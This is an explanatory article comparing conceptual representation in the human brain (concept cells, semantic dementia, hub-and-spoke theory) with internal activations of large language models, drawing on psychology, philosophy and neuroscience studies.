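# Concepts in the human brain and in large language models: what is known about each and how far they can be compared

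## What a concept is and what it means to represent one

A concept is a body of stored information about a kind of thing, an individual or a property. A person or machine uses it to recognise instances, draw inferences and build thoughts. Someone who has the concept of a dog can recognise a dog in the street, expect it to bark, and understand a new sentence about a dog. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sort things into kinds and reason about them, although they learn mostly from text. Neuroscientists have studied for decades how brains store such knowledge. Researchers in a younger field, interpretability, look for it in the numbers that a language model computes. Whether brains and models store the same thing in any useful sense depends partly on what counts as a concept, and psychologists and philosophers have never agreed on that.

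### Concept, category, word and memory

The category of dogs is the animals themselves, which shed hair whether or not anyone thinks about them. The word "dog" is a sound or a string of letters. A Spanish speaker uses "perro" for the same animals, and a baby may recognise dogs before she can name them. A memory of Rover stealing a sausage at a barbecue is about one dog on one afternoon. The concept is what lets a person who has never met Rover guess that he has a liver and likes sausages.

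It is less clear how much of what a person knows about dogs belongs to the concept. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2010) includes only the information in long-term memory that people use by default when they categorise, reason or talk. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. People confirmed that skunks stink about equally fast whether or not the sentence they had just read was related to smell. They were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof, unless the sentence had described someone on a roof. So people think of the smell when they think of skunks in any context, but that one can walk on a roof is background knowledge they retrieve when they need it. By the same test, the concept of a dog probably includes the fact that dogs bark but not that they weigh less than a piano.

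Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, instead uses "concept" for the mental symbol that refers to dogs, for example, and "conception" for the information attached to that symbol. Researchers who compare brains with models mostly measure the information, so calling it the "concept" is more convenient for that purpose.

### Four accounts of what people store

According to the oldest account, people store a concept as a definition. For "dog", this would be a list of conditions that every dog meets and nothing else does. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence explain that a person would classify an animal by checking it against each condition, and one failure would rule it out. A person would learn the concept by assembling the conditions from experience. This account fits "bachelor", since people don't count a married man as a bachelor however much he lives like one. It fits "dog" badly, because some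 dogs lose legs, basenjis hardly bark, and nobody has produced a list that allows for such cases. Definitions also don't explain why people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, a finding that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) cites against the account.

The prototype account is best at explaining that difference in speed. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people store the properties that members of a category typically have, and sort a new thing by how many of them it shares. A Labrador shares nearly all of the typical dog properties and a hairless Chinese crested shares fewer, so the Labrador should be easier to sort. Shea reports the robust finding that people sort atypical members more slowly and make more mistakes with them. But when asked about a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most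 adults, and even children, answer that it is still a dog, although a count of its visible properties would favour "raccoon".

The exemplar account does without a summary. People store individual dogs and compare a newcomer with each of them. The difference from a prototype is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose someone remembers three dogs and then meets two new animals:

| | Floppy ears | Brown coat | Short tail | White paws |
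|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fido | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rex | yes | no | yes | no |
| Newcomer A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Newcomer B | yes | yes | yes | no |

A prototype made of the features most of the remembered dogs share matches newcomer B exactly, so a prototype model predicts that B should be easier to sort. In exemplar models, similarity usually falls steeply with each mismatch. Suppose a perfect match scores 1 and each mismatch multiplies the score by 0.2. Newcomer A matches Rover exactly and has two mismatches with each of the other two dogs, so it scores 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08. Newcomer B has one mismatch with each of the three dogs and scores only 0.6, so the exemplar model predicts that A should be easier to sort.

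In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer found that close resemblance to particular remembered members of a category mattered more than closeness to the average. Shea notes that such effects are most prominent when people learn new, artificial categories, often of geometrical figures or cartoon creatures. The account explains experts' reasoning less well. Machery describes a study in which landscapers, taxonomists and park workers judged how far conclusions about some trees would extend to others. They often argued from possible causal mechanisms, which a store of remembered trees does not supply.

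According to the fourth account, which psychologists call the "theory theory", a concept consists entirely of causal knowledge. People know, or assume, that dogs come from dogs and that something inside a dog makes it look and behave as it does. This account can therefore explain the case of the surgeon's raccoon. The psychologist Frank Keil found the same result with skunks. Children reliably judged that an animal born a skunk stays a skunk even after it comes to look and behave like a cat. But theories differ from person to person. A vet and a four-year-old share very few beliefs about what makes a dog a dog. If those beliefs fix the concept, the two have different concepts, and it becomes hard to explain how they can disagree about whether the animal across the road is a dog.

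### Machery's objection

Most psychologists now accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and theories, on different occasions and even for the same subject. Machery goes further and argues that psychology should give up the word "concept". In his view, a scientific term should pick out a natural kind, a class whose members share many important properties because of a common cause. Samples of water, for example, share properties because they consist of the same molecules. Prototypes, exemplars and theories hold different information, are used in different computations, and probably form through different kinds of learning. They share little beyond being stored in long-term memory and used in higher thought, which is how concepts were described to begin with.

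Machery cites a study he ran with Selja Seppälä as evidence against the view that they are three parts of a single concept. Participants were given pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of them accepted both sentences. Machery suggests that people base one answer on a theory of tomatoes and the other on a prototype, and that neither takes priority. He grants that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is that the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a second reading.

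Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, disputes the argument's premises. He sees no reason to restrict concepts to information that people retrieve by default. He also thinks they should be classified by how pieces of information are connected in memory, which determines how and when people retrieve them, rather than by type of content. He finds no relevant difference between prototypes, exemplars and theories in how their information is connected.

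The word will survive, I suspect most psychologists would say, but the warning has practical force for comparisons with machines.

Asking whether a language model "has the concept of a dog" combines several questions: whether it treats Labradors as better examples than Chinese cresteds, whether resemblance to one particular dog affects its judgments, and whether it classifies the surgeon's raccoon as a dog. The answers could differ for the same system.

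### Having, forming and representing

A person in dreamless sleep still has the concept of a dog. A toddler who is learning not to call cows "doggie" is forming that concept. Someone who hears claws on the kitchen floor and thinks of a dog is representing the concept at that moment.

Having a concept, forming one and representing one require different evidence. A brain recording measures activity while a person is representing a concept. To study how a concept forms, researchers have to measure before and after learning, or during it. Having a concept is a standing capacity, which they infer from many separate episodes. In a language model, having a concept corresponds roughly to the stored numbers that training leaves behind, forming one to the training itself, and representing one to the activity the model computes while it processes a particular text.

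### When a state represents something

An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, if the system uses the state because it carries that information, and if the state can be wrong. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed much the same three criteria for language models in 2023.

A state carries information about dogs if it varies reliably with the presence of dogs. This condition is easy to meet, and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that in this sense a person's heart rate represents their anxiety. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if carrying information were enough for representation, there would be no special barrier to language models representing the world.

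It is harder to show that a brain or model uses information than to show that the information is present. Signals leaving the retina already contain the information that a dog is in view, but in a form that the brain must process much further before acting on it. Researchers often train a simple classifier to detect "dog" from a recording of brain or model activity. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, but the brain or model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change that activity and see whether behaviour changes to match.

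Another example from Baker and colleagues shows why an account of representation must allow for error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a purely informational account gives no grounds for calling them mistaken.

Tree rings meet the information condition but fail the other two. NIST's *How Do You Measure the Age of a Tree?* recommends counting them and comparing the count with nearby trees, because rings can be missing or extra. But the tree doesn't use the count. Its wood carries water and holds up the trunk, and would do both even if the rings bore no relation to the years. If a missing ring leads a forester to the wrong age, the error is the forester's, because nothing in the tree depended on the count being right.

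An old-fashioned thermostat meets the use condition. It contains a metal strip that bends as it warms, so the bend carries information about temperature. When the room cools, the strip straightens and closes a circuit that starts the boiler. The maker put the strip there because its shape tracks temperature. But a hot lamp under the strip will bend it and keep the boiler off, even as the room gets cold.

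The strip counts as wrong only relative to its job, which is to keep the room warm. If we ignore that job, we could call the strip accurate, since it reliably tracks "warm room or lamp nearby". Baker and colleagues make the same argument about a patch of cortex that responds to faces. If the patch responded identically to an electrical socket that looks like a face, we could call it a perfect detector of "face or socket" unless we took into account its task of identifying people.

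So the thermostat represents temperature, at least given the job its makers assigned it. A better conclusion than that the conditions are too weak, as some will argue, is that representing something takes much less than having a concept of it. The strip only switches a boiler, and it supports no inference from cold to ice. Many philosophers also require that concepts recombine freely and connect to the world in the right way, and the strip meets neither requirement.

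*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the error condition, partly because tying representation to success at one task makes the resulting claims less general. This reason has some force, since the job of a state inside a language model is much harder to specify than a thermostat's. But dropping the condition loses an important distinction. If a model's "dog" state also appears for wolves, we need some standard of error to tell whether the model mistakes wolves for dogs or has a concept that includes both.

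### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm.

Suppose Ann and Ben each add 17 and 25. Ann works in columns. She adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds the carried 1 to 1 and 2 to get 4. Ben starts at 25 and counts up seventeen steps. Both get 42, and no number of correct answers would show that they use different methods, but their timing and errors would. Ben takes longer when he has to count up by a larger number, while Ann's time depends on how many digits there are. Ben's mistakes tend to be off by one, whereas Ann is off by ten when she forgets a carry. Ann's column procedure could also be carried out by a different physical system, such as an abacus or a silicon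 chip.

A brain and a language model that both continue "the dog began to" with "bark" are in the position of Ann and Ben. They have little in common physically, and their tasks match only partly, because brains do much more than continue sentences. Researchers want to know at which level the two agree, and above all whether they reach similar answers by similar steps over similarly organised information. In *Linguistics and human brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) take a model's ability to predict brain activity from its internal activity as evidence that it captures dimensions relevant to human language processing, but they say that claims about a shared mechanism need further evidence from behaviour, timing, causal tests and biology.

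### What researchers record from a brain

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so the information lies mostly in which neurons fire, how often and when.

Implanted electrodes measure the electrical activity of neurons most directly. Surgeons place them in some people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and patients may agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in. Very fine wires record the spikes of single neurons, and larger contacts record the summed activity of many thousands. Few patients have these implants, and surgeons choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need.

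Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to detect the weak magnetic fields that arise when tens of thousands of neurons are active together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but researchers can only estimate where in the brain the signal began.

Functional MRI covers the whole brain and locates activity to within a few millimetres. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity and peak about five seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons. Baker and colleagues caution that if researchers fail to find the concept "dog" in fMRI data, the brain may still carry the information in a pattern too fine or too brief for the scanner to detect.

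### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. "Dog" is usually one token, while "dachshund" may be several. The model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is thousands long in large models. A vector can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the distance between two vectors can be measured.

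The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and those of the tokens before it. As a result, "bark" has a different vector after a sentence about a spaniel than after one about an oak. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. The model uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

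Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. For each token, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that govern its calculations, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Developers usually train chatbots further on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and many current models also take in images.

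Anyone with a model's weights can read every activation exactly, change one, and run the same sentence again, which nobody can do with a human brain.

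## Neurons that respond to one person, object or idea

Neuroscientists come closest to that kind of access in epilepsy patients, whose implanted electrodes can record the spikes of single neurons. Surgeons often place the electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which consists of the hippocampus and the cortex around it. People need this part of the brain to form new memories of events. Some of its neurons fire when a patient sees one particular person, and fire again when the patient reads or hears that person's name. Researchers call these neurons concept cells, but they disagree about whether the cells represent concepts.

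### How researchers found concept cells

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up with eight recording wires on each probe, up to four probes per patient and seven to ten days of recording. Software then sorts the spikes by their shape. When it cannot separate the spikes of several neurons, researchers count them together as one "unit", so published unit totals include both single neurons and small groups of neurons.

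In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported on 993 units in eight patients. Each patient first looked at roughly 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The team then tested whether units that had fired to a picture also responded to other pictures of the same person or thing. They found that 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. One neuron in the hippocampus fired to every picture that showed Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly at all to other famous faces, buildings or animals.

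Different photographs of Jennifer Aniston still look somewhat alike, so in 2009 Quian Quiroga's group added names, whose sound has nothing in common with a photograph except the person it refers to. Patients saw three pictures of each person or object, read the name on a screen and heard a computer pronounce it. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the result for one hippocampal neuron, which fired to all three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. A neuron in another patient did the same for Saddam Hussein. The Oprah Winfrey neuron also fired to Whoopi Goldberg, but more weakly.

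Later recordings showed that such neurons can also respond to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala, just in front of the hippocampus, that fired in response to a picture of a banana, the word "banana" and the smell of banana.

Not every selective neuron generalises this well. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, report that 72% in the 2009 study responded across different pictures of the same item. In an earlier study from their own laboratory, 53% passed a stricter test of abstraction.

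### Why they are not grandmother cells

Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students about an imaginary surgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing every neuron that responded to her, and then moved on to "grandmother cells". The joke gave a name to the serious hypothesis that "a single cell might respond to one and only one object or person" (quoted in Dehaene, 2023). *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that science writers soon linked the Jennifer Aniston neuron to this idea, although Quian Quiroga did not believe he had found grandmother cells.

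The 2005 study tested 993 units with about 90 pictures, which gave about 89,000 pairings of a unit with a picture. If each unit responded to exactly one of the 10,000 or more things that an adult can recognise, the study should have found about nine responses. Instead, 132 units responded, each to nearly 3% of the pictures on average, or about two and a half of them. That makes roughly 330 responses, or about 0.4% of the pairings.

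Stephen Waydo and colleagues made a fuller estimate in 2006. They worked out what fraction of all items a typical neuron would have to respond to for the recordings to come out as they did. Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, give the plausible range from that work as 0.2% to 1%. The same fraction answers two questions, if we assume that the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons and that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things:

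| Fraction of items a neuron responds to | Neurons that respond to one item | Items that one neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 million | 20 to 60 |
| 0.5% | 5 million | 50 to 150 |
| 1% | 10 million | 100 to 300 |

These fractions are probably too high. Researchers choose pictures that patients know well, because familiar things are more likely to make these neurons fire, and the wires miss neurons that stay silent for the whole session. But even if the fraction were only a twentieth of a per cent, half a million neurons would respond to Jennifer Aniston, and each would respond to five to fifteen things.

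Researchers sometimes find a neuron that responds to two items. *A theory of the brain* lists one that responded to the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. So concept cells belong to a sparse code, in which few neurons are active for each item. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many neurons represents the item, and a single neuron reveals little about it.

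### The person or the face

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* that some neurons respond to several people because their faces look similar. Patients viewed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. The team used an artificial network trained to recognise faces to place each photograph in a space where similar faces lie close together. Some neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus responded to several unrelated celebrities whose faces fell in the same region of that space. On this account, a neuron that seems to stand for one actress may respond to a type of face of which she was the only example among the pictures.

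A larger study, *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, makes a similar claim about objects. It reports on 3,173 neurons in four experiments and finds that neurons respond to particular regions of a space of high-level visual properties. These regions stayed the same when patients saw new pictures.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject the conclusion about faces. Patients in that study saw each photograph only once, and the team counted a response when firing rose two standard deviations above its resting level, a threshold that produces many false positives; the 2005 study required five. They also consider the regions oddly shaped, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. Neurons that responded to a single person took 438 milliseconds to do so, long after the brain has analysed what a picture looks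 like. Finally, celebrities who look alike may also be linked by what people know about them.

They offer their own counterexample. One neuron responded to photographs of Mr T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, who looks nothing like Mr T, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three men acted in *Rocky* films.

These objections differ in strength. Ten photographs of each celebrity amount to ten trials per person, even if each photograph appears once, and information about a face's appearance could arrive late. Responses to written names are a harder problem for Cao's account, because a resemblance between faces would not make a neuron fire to a string of letters. They rule out a purely visual explanation for any neuron that responds to a person's written name as well as their picture. But researchers have tested many selective neurons only with pictures, and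 some of those neurons may well respond to appearance.

If they do, the likeness is probably not simple. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* tested whether neurons track physical properties of a face, such as its shape and skin tone. In one of the tasks, about 6% of the neurons appeared to, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### The person or the occasion

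In rats and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus change their firing when the surroundings or the task change, which helps keep memories of different occasions separate. A human neuron might likewise respond to Jackie Chan in one story but not in another.

Rey and colleagues tested this with four short stories per session. Two stories featured one person and two featured another, though in some sessions the repeated item was a place. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazú waterfalls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan. Patients learned the stories and retold them aloud 10 to 15 times while the team recorded 737 units in nine patients.

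During learning, 33 units responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of the 33 fired differently in the two stories about the same person. Rey and colleagues could analyse 22 of these units while patients retold the stories without seeing the person's picture. Sixteen still responded differently to the two people, but none responded differently to the two stories. They also trained a statistical decoder on all the units together. During learning, it identified the person in 84% of trials but the story in only 46%, when guessing would give 50%.

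They conclude that the human brain distinguishes memories of different occasions by activating different combinations of neurons. A memory of meeting Ann in a café would activate the neurons for Ann and those for the café, and a memory of meeting her in a park would activate the same neurons for Ann and those for the park.

Other researchers report neurons that do respond to a specific occasion. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, describe neurons that fire to a particular combination of elements rather than to any one of them. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports that some neurons fired differently when particular words were repeated in a list, whereas a neuron that responded to a word's meaning should have fired both times.

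Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiments with imagined episodes compared learning and recall on a single trial. A patient might also have thought of the same person both times, so an ordinary concept cell could look like a neuron for the episode. Ruling this out requires memories that share a person, as in Rey's stories. Quian Quiroga was also a senior member of Rey's team, so the criticism and the main counter-evidence are not independent. On the other side of the debate, *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* acknowledges that earlier evidence for sparse episode signals came from one task and one research group, and tests for them in another group's recordings.

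If each story in Rey's study had activated 0.5% of neurons, as a familiar item may do, the four stories should have produced roughly 15 neurons tied to a story among the 737 units recorded. The team found only one neuron that the story affected at all during learning. So either far fewer than 0.5% of neurons respond to a given episode, or these neurons stop responding when someone hears the same story a dozen times. The second possibility remains open, since real episodes happen only once. The study also didn't test the proposal about combinations, because with about 35 units per session the team would rarely have recorded both a neuron for the café and one for Ann.

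### Knowledge or a pointer to it

Concept cells might not hold any knowledge about the people or things they respond to. The patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found, on both sides of his brain. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that he did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge, apart from slight deficits that researchers later attributed to damage further forward in the temporal lobe. If concept cells stored this knowledge, he should have lost far more of it.

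An older theory of the hippocampus suggests that the cells may instead work as an index, like the entries in a library catalogue. The entry for Jennifer Aniston would contain little about her, but it would reactivate the areas of cortex that store her face, her voice and her films. The brain would record a meeting with her by linking her entry to the entry for the place.

Mackay and colleagues found evidence that fits this theory. They recorded 3,681 units in 13 patients, who saw pictures in the squares of a three-by-three grid and later had to tap the square where each had appeared. The task was hard enough that patients succeeded about half the time. In the hippocampus, the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, neurons that responded to a particular picture fired more strongly on the trials that patients later remembered. Neurons that responded to a location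 showed the same effect in the nearby parahippocampal cortex. The firing of a picture's neurons therefore helps to predict whether someone will remember a detail of an event, in this case where the picture was. This does not establish that the firing causes the memory, since patients may simply have paid more attention on some trials. They were also slightly quicker to tap the picture on trials they later remembered.

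*Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* argues the opposite, that concept cells carry factual knowledge. These cells respond to anything that brings their item to mind, they also occur outside the hippocampus, and the tasks that reveal them do not require patients to remember when or where anything happened.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the items a neuron responds to are linked by personal experience rather than by category. A neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. They admit that such examples can be hard to classify. Another neuron responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*, and the patient may have known of the connection as a fact or remembered watching the film.

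Recordings from a larger group of patients suggest that the cells are more than arbitrary labels. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the activity for some members of a category could also recognise the activity for members left out of its training. If the cells were arbitrary labels, the patterns for two animals would be no more alike than those for an animal and a chair. So neurons in the medial temporal lobe carry some information about categories, even though H.M.'s case indicates that the main store is elsewhere. If a concept is defined as a stored body of information, a concept cell can represent Jennifer Aniston without containing the concept of her.

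### Word meaning during speech

Most of these experiments showed one picture at a time, but people usually encounter concepts within a conversation or text. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* used a reading task, which is closer to this. Hippocampal neurons that responded to a particular noun fired again when a pronoun such as "she" referred back to it. Since "she" could refer to anyone, the neurons' response must have depended on whom the sentence was about.

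Studies of continuous speech often represent word meanings with embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words or passages. Words with related meanings have nearby vectors. A word's static embedding is the same in every sentence, whereas its contextual embedding changes with the surrounding text, as a language model's activations do.

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 133 neurons in ten people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. The neurons were in the left prefrontal cortex rather than the hippocampus. The team used static embeddings with 300 dimensions to group the words into nine domains, including food, animals, actions and family. Nineteen neurons (14%) responded selectively to a domain, and 16 of those responded to only one. A decoder using all the selective neurons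 picked the right domain for new words 31% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The neurons' responses to words depended on context. The team measured selectivity on a scale from 0, for equal responses to all domains, to 1, for responses to a single domain. Nine selective neurons averaged 0.34 when people heard sentences, but 0.19 when they heard the same words in random order. Neurons also responded differently to words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son". Recordings from another 154 neurons, made with a different type of electrode in three people, gave similar results.

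These neurons are much less specific than concept cells, since one that responds to "food" does not single out carrots. The analysis also looked only for neurons that fit one of the nine domains. A neuron that responded to "carrot", "sister" and "behind" could have been counted as unselective even if it carried a lot of information.

Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. For each word, they treated the firing of all the neurons recorded together as a vector, with one number per neuron, and compared these vectors with the words' embeddings. Words with similar embeddings produced similar patterns of firing when the embeddings came from contextual models such as BERT. With static embeddings from Word2Vec, words with more similar embeddings produced less similar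 firing. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories.

Among words with very similar meanings, the relation was reversed even for contextual embeddings. Franch and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus keeps such words further apart to avoid confusing them. This is plausible, but the result changes direction with the choice of embedding, so it needs careful replication. Contextual embeddings could also match brain activity partly because words close together in a story tend to have similar contexts and neurons' firing drifts slowly over time. The team presented the result as a conference poster in September 2025. In 2026 Yan and Hayden, who work with Franch, referred to it as published but named no journal, so its peer-review status is unclear.

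A related peer-reviewed study from the same laboratory found that hippocampal neurons preserve the relations between concepts when bilingual people switch languages. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* cites it as a 2026 paper in *Cell*. According to Baylor College of Medicine, where the team works, those relations are read out from the neurons differently in each language.

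Yan and Hayden's preprint extends Franch's result with recordings from 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients, who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts containing 7,346 words. Groups of neurons with similar tuning did not correspond to single categories. Of 13 such groups, only one responded to words closer in meaning than expected by chance, and four responded to words further apart than expected by chance. Yan and Hayden call this pattern polysemantic coding, a term they borrow from research on language models, where single units also respond to unrelated things.

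They also ran the same analyses on simulated concept cells. The simulated cells responded to far fewer words, carried less information per word, and showed almost no match with the arrangement of meanings in GPT-2, an early language model. But podcasts are a difficult test for slow neurons, because a late response to one word would overlap with the next word. The words came at about 2.6 per second, while in Rey's experiment information about a person peaked about half a second after the picture appeared.

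### How both codes could be present

Some of the disagreement may come from how many things each experiment presents. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things that a person knows. If an experimenter shows the person 90 of those 20,000 things, the neuron will usually respond to one or none, and if it responds to one it will look like a concept cell. If the person hears 2,000 different words, the same neuron may respond to ten unrelated ones and look polysemantic.

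But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Yan and Hayden simulated concept cells with such fractions, from 0.2% to 1%, and the real neurons responded much more broadly than the simulated ones. A neuron's responses may also differ in size. In Rey's study, one hippocampal neuron rose from about 5 spikes per second to about 30 when the patient saw the television host Diego Topa. If the same neuron varied between 4 and 7 spikes per second during speech, depending on the word, a strict test for selective responses would detect only the response to Diego Topa. Across hundreds of neurons, though, the small variations could together represent each word's meaning in detail. The same cells would then carry a sparse code in their large responses and a distributed code in their small ones.

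Yan and Hayden regard concept cells as one end of a continuum. They think isolated pictures favour dedicated neurons, while speech, with thousands of concepts in quick succession, favours mixed ones. This might also explain why their neurons changed their tuning between stories in all 15 patients, while almost none of Rey's did. Rey's team followed strong responses to a few familiar people, whereas Yan and Hayden estimated each neuron's response to nouns in general. To find out whether one neuron can do both, researchers would have to screen it with pictures and names, then record it during an hour of speech that mentions the same people.

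## Where the cortex keeps general knowledge

H.M.'s case suggests that general knowledge depends mainly on areas outside the medial temporal lobe. The best evidence about which areas comes from people with the opposite problem to his. In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were gradually losing their knowledge of objects and words but could still perceive things well and remember everyday events. Clinicians now call this condition semantic dementia.

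### What people lose in semantic dementia

*Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* recounts how Warrington's patients lost the specific features of meaning before the general ones. A patient might first fail to tell a spaniel from a terrier, then a dog from a cat, and might eventually not know that a dog is an animal. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, stresses that concepts fade gradually and blur into similar ones rather than dropping out one at a time. How familiar and typical a thing is strongly affects how well patients do with it.

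People with semantic dementia are losing knowledge itself, so the loss shows up however researchers test for it. They have trouble with words, pictures, sounds, smells and objects they can touch, and also when they speak, write, draw or use tools. People with word deafness, by contrast, have lost one route to their knowledge. They struggle to understand a word they hear, but they know all about the same thing when they read its name or see a picture of it.

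Arruda and Quian Quiroga list grammar, fluent speech and memory for events as relatively preserved. Patients also still understand quantities, which probably depends on the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. When researchers match test items for familiarity and similar factors, patients rarely do worse on one category, such as animals, than on another.

The disease destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes (the anterior temporal lobes) on both sides of the brain. Patients who have lost more volume and metabolic activity there have worse knowledge, according to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*. Neurologists overlooked this region for a long time because they had learned about language mostly from strokes, which rarely damage the region on both sides.

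Degeneration has no sharp boundary, though, so patients cannot show exactly which part of the region matters. The tips of the lobes shrink most, but Lambon Ralph reports that loss of knowledge correlates most closely with low metabolism further back, on the underside of the lobe.

### Disrupting the region in healthy people

Researchers can use transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) to disrupt a smaller area for a few minutes in someone without brain damage. A coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses, which induce electric currents in the cortex beneath.

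In *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010) applied one magnetic pulse per second for ten minutes to the left anterior temporal lobe, a left parietal area involved in handling objects, or a control site at the back of the head. Before and after the stimulation, the nine participants named pictures and read six-digit numbers aloud.

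Stimulation of the anterior temporal lobe slowed picture naming but not number reading. It slowed the naming of both living things and man-made objects, whether or not people handle those objects. Stimulation of the parietal area slowed only the naming of man-made objects that people handle. Stimulation of the control site had no effect, and people made no more errors after stimulation at any site.

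The contrast between the two areas fits the idea that the first serves all concepts and the second stores how to handle things. But the study was small, and some effects only just reached statistical significance. The team also reports no direct test of whether parietal stimulation affected the two kinds of man-made object differently. They found a significant effect for one kind but not for the other, which is weaker evidence of a difference.

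It is also hard to be sure where the pulses act. In *Using a combination of fMRI and anterior temporal lobe rTMS*, Binney and Lambon Ralph (2015) scanned people after stimulating one anterior temporal lobe. Activity had fallen at three other sites on the same side that are involved in meaning, and had risen in the opposite anterior temporal lobe. The slower naming could therefore come partly from changes at those other sites. The TMS results support the evidence from dementia, but they do not show that general knowledge is kept in one place.

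### The hub-and-spoke account

Lambon Ralph and his colleagues explain both sets of results with the hub-and-spoke account. The spokes are regions that each hold one type of information, such as shape, sound or movement, and the hub is an area in the anterior temporal lobes that links them. Suppose someone walks into a room and sees a piano:

1. Visual regions respond to its shape, including the wooden case and the row of keys.
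2. Activity spreads from there to the hub and produces a pattern that stands for pianos in general. This pattern resembles the one for harpsichords more than the one for sideboards, even though a closed upright piano looks rather like a sideboard.
3. Activity spreads from the hub to the other spokes, so the person can also recall the sound of a piano, the finger movements for playing it and the word "piano".
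4. Other regions, including some in the frontal lobe, favour whichever of these properties the person needs. Someone who wants to play needs the finger movements, while someone who has to push the piano across the room needs to know that it is heavy.

Timothy Rogers and colleagues built a simple artificial network on this plan in 2004. They gave it one type of information about a thing, such as an elephant's outline, and trained it to produce the rest through a shared middle layer. When they damaged that layer, the network lost fine distinctions before broad ones, as patients do, even though it had no separate stores for specific and general knowledge. This happened because telling a piano from a harpsichord requires a nearly exact pattern in the middle layer, while a rough one is enough to classify both as musical instruments.

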